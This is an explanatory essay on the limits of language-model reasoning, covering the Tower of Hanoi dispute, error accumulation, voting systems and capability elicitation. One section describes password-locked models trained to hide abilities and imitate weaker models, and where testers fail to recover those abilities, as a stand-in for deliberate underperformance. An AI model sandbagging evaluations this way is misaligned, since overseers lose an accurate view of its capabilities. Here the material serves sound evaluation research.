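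Similarly, a model that must begin its reply by saying whether a valid rota exists has to decide before it has written any shifts. If it can write a draft first, it can try to construct a rota and then report whether it succeeded. Drafting helps with ordinary rotas, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer when the rules are so restrictive that every known method of finding a rota takes too long.

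### A proof about learning human behaviour

Iris van Rooij and colleagues have argued that the obstacle lies in learning and applies to all attempts to produce human-like intelligence by machine learning. In their formal version of the problem, a learner receives examples of situations paired with what people did in them, and must find a program that behaves as a person would noticeably more often than chance. They argue that a fast general method for doing this would also solve problems that most theorists believe have no fast solution.

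Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It assumes that the pairs of situations and behaviour could follow any pattern, including patterns constructed to be as hard as possible to learn. But human behaviour is highly structured, and some method might be able to learn it even if no method can learn every possible pattern.

The same distinction explains why the memorising program needed so much data. Without assumptions about how one answer relates to another, a learner has to see nearly every question. But a short rule generates all the answers to addition questions, so a learner that favours short rules can find it from relatively few examples.

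Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. A repaired proof would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour, to show that such behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst patterns. It would also have to account for the learning system's biases, meaning the kinds of pattern the system tends to find first, because these can make a task easy for one system and hopeless for another. The objection doesn't show that machine learning will succeed. Whether a model can learn to draw up good rotas from a hospital's past ones depends on the regularities in those rotas and on the model's biases, and the proof doesn't cover either.

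## The Tower of Hanoi: a measured collapse and the dispute over it

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried to measure directly how large a puzzle has to be before a particular model fails at it, which theorems about all language models do not predict. For *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they gave models four puzzles whose size they could increase one piece at a time, and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Newspapers reported the collapse, critics found faults in the test, and in November the researchers published a revised version with replies to the criticism.

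The dispute is mainly about reasoning models. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before answering, largely by rewarding attempts that end in a correct result.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

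Before the largest disk can move, the other n − 1 disks have to move to the middle peg, and afterwards they have to move back on top of the largest disk. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so T(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution without adding a new rule.

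The solutions to the other puzzles grow more slowly. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty square, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, stacks of blocks are rearranged by moving only the top ones.

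Shojaee and colleagues preferred puzzles to mathematics exams because models may have seen exam questions in training. In one American school competition, models did worse in 2025 than in 2024, although people did better.

The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They also tested two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and no model had tools. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, using a simulator to carry out the listed moves. One illegal move made an answer wrong, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

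### Where accuracy fell to zero

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, both kinds scored zero.

With its thinking mode on, Claude solved nearly every Tower of Hanoi puzzle with five disks. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Gary Marcus read the graphs as showing that it succeeded less than 80% of the time with seven disks and almost never with eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed with nine. Most models failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically made their first error on the fourth move.

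The models' reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which accuracy collapsed it unexpectedly began to shorten, even though most models had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how far these models can scale up their reasoning. The curve does not show whether stopping early caused the failures or the models stopped early because their attempts were going badly.

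In another test, the researchers put the standard recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure.

Critics replied that the models already knew this procedure, so the prompt gave them nothing new. The researchers therefore repeated the test with Checker Jumping, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the procedure they supplied for that puzzle was a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and goes back when it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to search, so the second test does not separate finding a solution from executing one.

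### Whether the answers were too long

One objection, associated with a reply by Lawsen, was that the larger puzzles required more text than the models could write. At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, well over their output limit. The prompt also required models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their reasoning. They would therefore need room for the list at least twice, so even 12 disks might not fit.

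The objection is correct for the largest puzzles, and the revised paper leaves out those with more than 12 disks. But the objection does not explain the collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 2,600 tokens. The first error also came long before the end, at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time. Each request started from the position the previous one had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still began to fail at around eight. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they did worse and had trouble from four disks onwards. Most of these conversations contained no illegal moves, but the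 copies moved disks back and forth without reaching the goal.

### Impossible river crossings

A second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but the original paper included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. The revision removes them but understates the reason, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs.

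Shojaee and colleagues point out that their main finding does not depend on these cases, because most of the models already failed at three pairs. This is a fair defence of the measurement, but the limit did not hold for a model tested later, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable puzzles, and it had little trouble with those with a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

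The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. In a four-person boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far fewer sequences of crossings work.

The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty when comparing puzzles. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that how much of a puzzle a model can learn also depends on how many actions are available at each step and how local the effect of each action is. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, but they had no measurements of the training data.

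### A program instead of a list

Critics also proposed asking a model for a program that solves the puzzle. A few lines of code can produce the moves for any number of disks, so it would not have to write out hundreds of moves itself.

Neither side seems to doubt that models could supply the code. Marcus notes that many versions are freely available on the web. Shojaee and colleagues think standard solutions were probably in the training data, and they see this as a reason not to accept a program as an answer. They compare accepting one to letting a student use software to solve an integral in an exam meant to test whether the student understands integration.

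The comparison works if the question is whether a model can execute a procedure accurately, since a remembered program is no evidence of that. But the paper also draws conclusions about reasoning in general, and someone who wrote the program without having seen it before would have shown a good understanding of the puzzle, even if they made a mistake when moving the disks by hand. Allowing a program also changes how much work the task takes, as a calculator does for multiplication.

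### Marcus's reading

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of neural networks, took the Apple results as support for an argument he has made since 1998. He holds that neural networks generalise to cases that resemble their training data but tend to fail outside that range. He found it embarrassing that expensive models could not reliably solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon had solved with an AI program in 1957.

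He also acknowledged a weakness in the paper's argument, which is that many people make mistakes with eight disks too. He replied that we build computers because people are unreliable at long, tedious calculations, and that a general artificial intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of machines. He added that people often fail because they run out of memory, which does not explain the failure of a model with gigabytes of it. Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told him that the argument was that the models' written reasoning did not look logical and that giving them the algorithm had not helped, not that humans have no limits.

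Marcus's point about reliability is a good reason not to use these models unchecked for long procedures. It is weaker as evidence about reasoning, since he does not conclude that people who fail at eight disks cannot reason. The claim about training data is also hard to test on this puzzle. If the web is full of solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, as Marcus observes, eight disks may not be outside the range of the training data.

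### How small errors add up

A model might also fail at long puzzles because it makes occasional mistakes. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n moves right with probability p^n. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it would complete the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks without a mistake about 36% of the time.

| Accuracy per move | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 20 disks (1,048,575 moves) | Moves until success falls to 50% |
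|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically 0% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 77% | 36% | Practically 0% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 97% | 90% | Practically 0% | 6,931 |
| 99.9999% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 35% | 693,147 |

Yann LeCun has used the same arithmetic to argue that models which write one token at a time are fundamentally unreliable. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, and the model can never correct it, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows, however small e is.

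The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. The Apple results do not fit the first assumption. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so at a constant error rate it would roughly square the success rate. A model that solves 80% of seven-disk puzzles should then solve about 64% of eight-disk puzzles, but Claude solved almost none. It usually completed all 127 moves with seven disks but typically went wrong by about move 50 with eight, so something about the larger puzzle made errors more likely from the start.

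Random token sampling was not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable token, it failed at eight disks instead of nine.

The assumption that errors are permanent is the most doubtful. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player can undo any legal move, and the Apple simulator accepted solutions with unnecessary moves. An illegal move in the final list makes the solution fail, but a model can check a draft before it answers. Suppose it makes an error on 0.1% of moves, catches 99% of those errors and tries again. Its error rate falls to about 0.001%, and it solves the ten-disk puzzle about 99% of the time.

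LeCun's formula still applies to errors that are not caught, so the outcome depends on how good the checking is. The models that Apple tested checked their work poorly. On the hardest puzzles, they often settled on a wrong solution early in their reasoning and used the remaining tokens without correcting it.

### A million moves without an error

External software can help if models cannot catch enough of their own errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks.

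Meyerson and colleagues built on *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), in which Sinha and colleagues studied long execution with a synthetic task. As Meyerson and colleagues summarise it, the paper found that models fail at tasks with many steps even when the prompt contains a correct plan, which agrees with Apple's test of the recursive procedure. The paper also concluded, more hopefully, that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the tasks a model can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on an ordinary benchmark, but it makes the tasks that a model can complete half the time ten times as long, as the last column of the table shows.

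MAKER calls a model separately for each move. The prompt contains only the information needed for that move, so the model doesn't have to read the thousands of moves that came before. The model replies with the move and the resulting position, which the software copies into the next prompt.

The software also repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. It throws out badly formatted replies, because a model that gets the format wrong may have made other mistakes too. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

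p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 99% and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, so the whole solution for 20 disks would be right about a third of the time. With k = 4, it picks a wrong move about once in 96 million moves, and the solution would be right 99% of the time, using about four calls per move. Even with p = 90%, requiring a lead of eight votes would give a success rate of about 98%, using ten calls per move. The error rate falls exponentially as k rises, while the number of calls grows only in proportion to k.

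Meyerson and colleagues report that MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and that relatively small models without long reasoning were enough. This directly answers LeCun's argument, because the underlying model made errors often enough that, if uncorrected, they would have ruined the solution many times over.

Whether the ability belongs to the model or the system depends on the budget. The model can solve 20 disks if the budget allows outside software to store the position and count votes. MAKER is no evidence that the model can produce the whole list of moves in one reply, and Meyerson and colleagues present the result as something a single model could not do alone.

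Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If the model had been clearly more likely to choose a wrong move at some position, more votes would have made the system more likely to choose it too. MAKER's success therefore suggests that the model was more likely to choose the right move than any wrong one at every one of a million positions.

That is much easier than planning the solution, because the Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for the next move. The smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns between there is only one legal move that doesn't involve it. Few practical jobs can be divided into such simple steps. For example, someone drawing up a rota for 40 nurses cannot tell from the shifts filled so far whether the next choice will cause a conflict three weeks later. Meyerson and colleagues take the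 division into steps as given, and describe finding a good one automatically as an open question.

MAKER got much further with smaller models, so Gemini's failure with eight disks shows a limit of one model under the procedure that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used. Their procedure also divided the puzzle into parts, but it did not correct a wrong move before the next request.

### A proposed ceiling at about 20 to 30 steps

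In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the transformer architecture itself limits how many exact steps a model can carry out in a chain of thought. In their main test, a model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, writing out the row after each swap. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and the horizon is the depth at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%.

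They tested twelve models, the newest of which was Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The horizons ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, to 31 for o3-mini. GPT-4o solved 87.5% of puzzles with a depth of up to 10, 43.0% of those between 21 and 30, and 6.6% of those beyond 50. The horizons were similar, between 19 and 30, for the four models they tested on tasks drawn from software bugs, websites and databases.

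The researchers then tried several kinds of help on puzzles deeper than 20:

| Help given | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 17% to 42% correct |
| The smallest number of swaps needed | 3.6 to 6.9 points better |
| Encouragement to reason at length | 0.6 to 1.2 points better |
| Fine-tuning on 5,000 worked solutions (Llama 3.1 8B only) | 0.9 points better |
| A program that solves the puzzle exactly | 76% to 94% correct |

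The last result is a good practical reason to give such work to ordinary software. It explains little about why the models failed without a program, because the program did all the rearranging. The models only had to pass the puzzle to the program and report its answer, and they made the remaining errors in those two steps.

The theory does not establish a ceiling either. Guo and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much information one layer of attention can read. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions, the limit is about 18,000 bits, while the order of 16 items takes only 44, and they acknowledge that this limit is not what stops the models. Theorems on state tracking also show that a transformer can in principle track a state indefinitely if it writes the state down after every step.

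Their explanation is that a model's attention spreads more thinly as its chain of thought gets longer, so errors become more likely. For GPT-4o, they estimate an error rate of 2% at the start that rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. The probability of d correct steps is then at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²),

which gives 50% at 22 steps and 35% at 30, close to the measured 34%. The agreement is weak support for the explanation, because they chose the two numbers to fit the same results. By their own calculation, the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that the formula requires. They did not measure the rest.

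Errors also clustered. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This contradicts the assumption in LeCun's argument that errors are independent, but it also suggests that these models tend to make further mistakes after an error instead of correcting it.

Guo and colleagues regard the fine-tuning result as the best evidence for an architectural ceiling. If the models merely had bad habits, they argue, training on ideal solutions should help more. But they fine-tuned only one model, with 8 billion parameters, on one fairly small set of examples. The networks that Yao and colleagues trained on four-hop questions also looked incapable until they were trained on far more data or in a better order. Guo and colleagues accept that they would need larger models and datasets to tell a capacity limit from a lack of data.

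They also found longer horizons in wider models. Two open models with 70 and 72 billion parameters had a horizon of 28, compared with 19 and 20 for two with 7 and 8 billion. The researchers admit that four models are too few to tell whether width matters or just overall size. The larger pair's figures are also odd, since Llama 3.3 70B has a horizon six steps longer than GPT-4o's but solved fewer of the puzzles deeper than 20 (24.6%, compared with 28.3%). For both results to hold, its accuracy would have to drop abruptly just past the horizon, but the proposed formula predicts a gradual decline.

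Another work titled *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), subtitled *Impossibility Results as Design Specifications for Trustworthy AI Systems*, puts the horizon of Llama 2 7B at about 27 on addition, logical proofs and navigation. That model is as wide as Llama 3.1 8B, which has a horizon of 20 in the test by Guo and colleagues. A limit set by the architecture should not vary this much with the task.

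The researchers also did not try some obvious kinds of help. A model can solve each of these puzzles in the fewest swaps by repeatedly swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order relative to the target, but none of the prompts suggested this method. Apple's results with supplied algorithms are a reason to doubt that the suggestion would help much, but before claiming a ceiling, one would have to try it. The researchers ran OpenAI's reasoning models at medium effort and describe the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds.

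The highest score is hard to reconcile with an architectural limit. It came from o3-mini, which beat the larger o3, and Guo and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's way of reasoning extended its horizon beyond what one would predict from its architecture. If so, more training or a larger token budget might extend the horizon further.

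## Hidden abilities: how far prompting and fine-tuning change the result

Encouraging models to reason at length improved accuracy by only about one percentage point on the puzzles that Guo and colleagues used. A similar instruction had a much larger effect in 2022, when Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to questions for a version of GPT-3. The model's accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

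The weights were the same before and after, so the low scores had reflected both the model and how the question was asked. Part of the gain came from the extra computation that written reasoning allows. Guo and colleagues' puzzles already required models to write out every step, so encouragement could add little.

Also in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions in the prompt instead of an instruction. The gains were usually larger for larger models, so anyone who tested the method only on small models could easily have dismissed it.

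### Prompting gains measured in training compute

Ten extra percentage points on a mathematics exam and ten on a general knowledge quiz are not equally hard to gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. It is based on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, because more training compute usually makes a model better at most things. The procedure has four steps:

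1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score.
2. Add the technique, such as a new prompt or a tool, and measure the higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised the GSM8K score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling the model to 540 billion parameters did. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute, and the gain from prompting was therefore equivalent to about a ninefold increase in training compute.

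Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own. They looked for cases where a smaller model with some technique beat a larger model without it, so most of their figures are lower bounds.

| Technique | Task | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times higher |
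| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | Unchanged |
| The same fine-tuning, including a translation tool | Translation | 1 (no gain) | Unchanged |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Mathematical word problems | More than 26 | 200 times higher |
| Software that searches through many attempts | Programming (HumanEval) | More than 10 | About 80 times higher |

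"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed techniques for improving models after training. Most of them improved benchmark performance by as much as increasing the training compute more than fivefold would. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The paper cites an estimate of $30 million to $90 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, and 1% of that is less than a million dollars, so far more people could afford to improve such a model than to train one.

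The individual figures are rough, and some are hard to take literally. When Davidson and colleagues had only two models to compare, they assumed that the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. If r times as much compute adds G points and the technique adds g points, the compute-equivalent gain is

r^(g/G).

For one question-answering test, they estimated that about ten times as much training compute had added 15 points, while a more elaborate agent scored 39 points higher than a simpler one. At that rate, matching the agent's improvement through training alone would take about 400 times as much compute (10^(39/15)). If the tenfold increase had added only 5 points, the figure would be about 63 million. A very large figure may therefore mean only that further training does little for that task. One of their estimates for a mathematics test was 1.2 million,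 and they call some of these results implausibly high.

They also give reasons why the figures in general may be too high. The largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, which exaggerates the benefit of the prompt, and they found much smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting with another set of models. Researchers also prefer to publish comparisons that make their method look good. The measure is also meaningless for tasks that no plain model can do at all, such as looking something up on the web.

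Even so, the estimates show roughly how much a careless test can understate a model's ability. An evaluator who tested the smaller PaLM on GSM8K without chain-of-thought prompting would have judged it as if it had been trained with about a ninth of its actual compute.

### Nested sentences and the instructions people received

A change of prompt can also reverse a comparison between models and people. In the sentence "The actors that the writer that the critics praise knows are tired", the verb "are" must agree with "actors", despite the two nouns and two verbs between them. Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and language models on agreement in nested sentences like this and found that people did better on the difficult ones.

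Millière and Rathkopf describe how Andrew Lampinen re-examined this result in 2023. He noticed that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received the sentences with no explanation. He added a few examples to the models' prompt to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as the people or better, and also succeeded on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

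The examples probably didn't teach the models English grammar, because a handful of sentences contains too little information for that. More likely, they showed the models what the task was, which is the role Harding and Sharadin give worked examples in general. After this result, no evidence remains that the models were worse than people at these sentences. The result doesn't show that models and people process the sentences in the same way, and the two can't be compared on the deepest sentences because the people never attempted them.

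A dispute about analogies was harder to resolve by matching the conditions. In one kind of problem, ABC becomes ABE, so MNO should become MNQ. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could equal or beat the average person on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet and found that the models did worse, which they took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

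Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap, because people also have to count but can easily look back at the rearranged alphabet. Giving the model an interpreter is more questionable than Lampinen's remedy, though, because the interpreter would do part of the task for the model, while Lampinen gave the models information that people had also received. Someone who thinks keeping track of an unfamiliar order is part of analogical reasoning would not accept the result.

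### Models with a password

In these cases nobody knew the model's true ability, so nobody could tell whether the best prompt had revealed all of it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding models' abilities and then trying to recover them.

They count a model as having an ability if it shows the ability under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words, a tester could reasonably ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

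Researchers hid an ability in a model by fine-tuning it to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers without the password. Because they knew how well the model did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance each method recovered.

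Their main tasks were programming, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and critiques, which explain what is wrong with a piece of code.

| What the testers used | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| One good demonstration | Often most of the hidden performance, on tasks with long answers |
| A few hundred good demonstrations | Most of the hidden performance on MMLU |
| Good demonstrations of critiques, in any number | Much less than the model achieved with the password |
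| Demonstrations by Llama 7B, a weaker model | More than Llama 7B's own accuracy, but often far less than with the password |
| Good demonstrations from one part of the locked material | Usually as much as with demonstrations from all of it, though results varied on MMLU |
| Good demonstrations from a subject that was never locked | Little |
| Only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones | Most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques, but only if the model's visible answers were good enough to start with |

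Except on MMLU, 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that MMLU needed more demonstrations because its answers are single choices, which contain less information than full solutions and are easier to memorise.

Correct demonstrations are not always enough to recover a hidden ability. In the critique task, the hidden ability came from reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and it was better than what the model learned by copying the reference critiques. The researchers recovered nearly all of the hidden ability on every task when they used demonstrations from the model that had supplied it, but nobody would have those demonstrations in a real evaluation.

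Without demonstrations, the main method was to generate 640 answers, keep the best 64, fine-tune the model on them and repeat 50 times. This can work only if some of the answers are right. If a locked model solved one problem in 10,000, a batch of 640 answers would contain a correct one only about 6% of the time. The weak model was very bad at competition mathematics, and a locked model that imitated it regained less of its ability there. When the researchers made a locked model output random tokens instead, there were no correct answers to reinforce.

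These failures matter most for the strongest models, because if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of every available expert, testers can give it only weak demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their results with Llama 7B suggest that this method could miss much of a model's ability.

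The successes may also make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had first trained the model to do each task well, so the hidden behaviour was probably more prominent than an ability nobody had trained deliberately. They added the lock at the end of training by fine-tuning, which may change a network only superficially. To check this, they trained small transformers from scratch with the lock in place, and these needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. A simple password is also only a rough stand-in for the deliberate underperformance that evaluators worry about in capable models.

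### When fine-tuning teaches the ability

Fine-tuning can also lead testers to overestimate what a model could already do. If a model succeeds after fine-tuning on a million examples, it may have learned the task from those examples, much as Yao and colleagues' networks learned to answer four-hop questions once they had enough training data.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why it matters for safety whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches it. If a dangerous ability is already present, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If training has to supply it, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. Scores may not be enough to distinguish the two cases, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can score the same before fine-tuning and improve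 by similar amounts afterwards.

The type of training also doesn't show whether a capability was elicited or created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour that the model could already reach more likely, and creation as adding to the behaviour it can reach. Training a model to copy good enough demonstrations can give it behaviour that it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning, despite its reputation for discovering new solutions, may only make existing behaviour more likely if it keeps the model close to its starting point.

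#### The amount of information

The most obvious test is how much training the model needs. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured this by the number of weights that training has to change. Adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred 16-bit numbers can hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. A new and complicated skill seems unlikely to fit into so little space.

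Donoway and colleagues count the information in the training data instead. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and trains on the right answer after each one. If it gave the right answer a probability p beforehand, that answer costs log₂(1/p) bits. This is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.0145 bits at 99%. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), adds up these costs over n training questions and subtracts what n new questions would cost the finished model:

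EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL,

where ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it and L is the finished model's average cost on new questions.

Two models might both start at 50% accuracy and finish at 99% after training on 100 questions. If the first reaches 99% after a single question, its EDL is about 1 bit. If the second guesses for the first 50 questions and only then reaches 99%, its EDL is about 49 bits, because it had to absorb much more from the data. Memorising random answers gives an EDL close to zero, because each answer takes one bit to encode during training and each new one still takes one bit afterwards.

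*Bits That Count* applied the measure to several families of models, on tasks ranging from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked these patterns to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

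A small EDL does not prove that the model already had the ability. For example, about 27 bits are enough to teach a model a customer's eight-digit account number that it has never seen. Donoway and colleagues also note that a model may first learn only the format of the answers, which causes an early burst of learning unrelated to the ability. Structure that a model learns on rare inputs contributes little to the total, so a dangerous skill that matters on one question in a thousand might barely change the average over all questions.

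#### Transfer and controls

Another sign of elicitation is improvement on tasks that the training did not cover. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model on both programming and mathematics and found that demonstrations in either could restore performance in both, even when the two had different passwords. Solved mathematics problems teach little about programming, so the improvement in programming must have come largely from ability the model already had. A lack of transfer is only weak evidence that an ability is missing, because training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

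A model can also outperform the source of its demonstrations. Several locked models did so after fine-tuning on Llama 7B's answers. On two of the four main tasks, accuracy rose slightly even after fine-tuning on answers from the model that the lock imitated. The models cannot simply have copied the additional correct answers. This is useful evidence of hidden ability when the demonstrations are poor, but a model may be unable to outperform expert demonstrations.

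*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adds a comparison with other models. The method fine-tunes a model several times for 100 steps, each time letting only a random fraction of the weights change. It divides the resulting score by the score from fine-tuning all the weights for the same number of steps. It then repeats the procedure on control models of similar size that supposedly lack the behaviour, and on other behaviours. If changing a tiny fraction of the weights reaches 80% of the full fine-tuning score in the suspect model but only 20% in the controls, the suspect model probably had the behaviour already.

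Simple counts of data or weights are open to the objection that some skills are just easy to learn. A control of this kind answers it, because an easy skill should be easy for the control models too. A weaker model can also serve as a control. If the same 50 demonstrations bring it to the same level, they may well have taught the skill. However, the evaluator has to assume that the controls lack the ability, which is the kind of claim the test was supposed to establish. Models from different developers have often trained on much of the same text, so they may all have the same hidden ability. Weaker models can also learn more slowly in general, which would make a stronger model's quick learning look like elicitation.

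Researchers can check all these methods on password-locked models, because they know which abilities they hid. But a method that correctly identifies an artificial lock might still fail on an ability hidden for some other reason.

### How much testers add to current models

Most evaluators receive a model after its developer has fine-tuned it to follow instructions, so it matters in practice how much further they can improve its performance. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied this using 195 tasks in areas such as programming, computer administration and research questions. METR's *Measuring post impact enhancements* (2024) compares the original GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, with later versions. In a simple agent that could run commands on a computer, the original version succeeded on 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released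 in June 2023 succeeded on 30%.

METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Two popular agent programs, AutoGPT and one based on LangChain, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model, so extra software can also hide a model's ability.

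METR took the results as tentative evidence that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has trained it well for such work. It cautioned that it had chosen tasks that suited its agents, which may have exaggerated the differences, and that it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the original GPT-4. On the other hand, it noted that it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and that the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, which might have more room for improvement because OpenAI had not worked on them.

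METR's newer comparison, *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), also found little benefit from more specialised software. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in the coding agents that their developers sell, and neither agent appeared to do better than METR's standard ones, one of which simply takes an action, reads the result and repeats. This is good evidence that these two models were not failing METR's tasks for lack of elaborate software, although all the agents compared might have failed to bring out the same abilities.

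#### Larger token budgets

More tokens have recently made a larger difference. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. Performance on mathematical and academic questions rose by about 22%, although the budget for one difficult academic test, Humanity's Last Exam, only went up to 5 million tokens. On one set of command-line tasks, scores kept improving even at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

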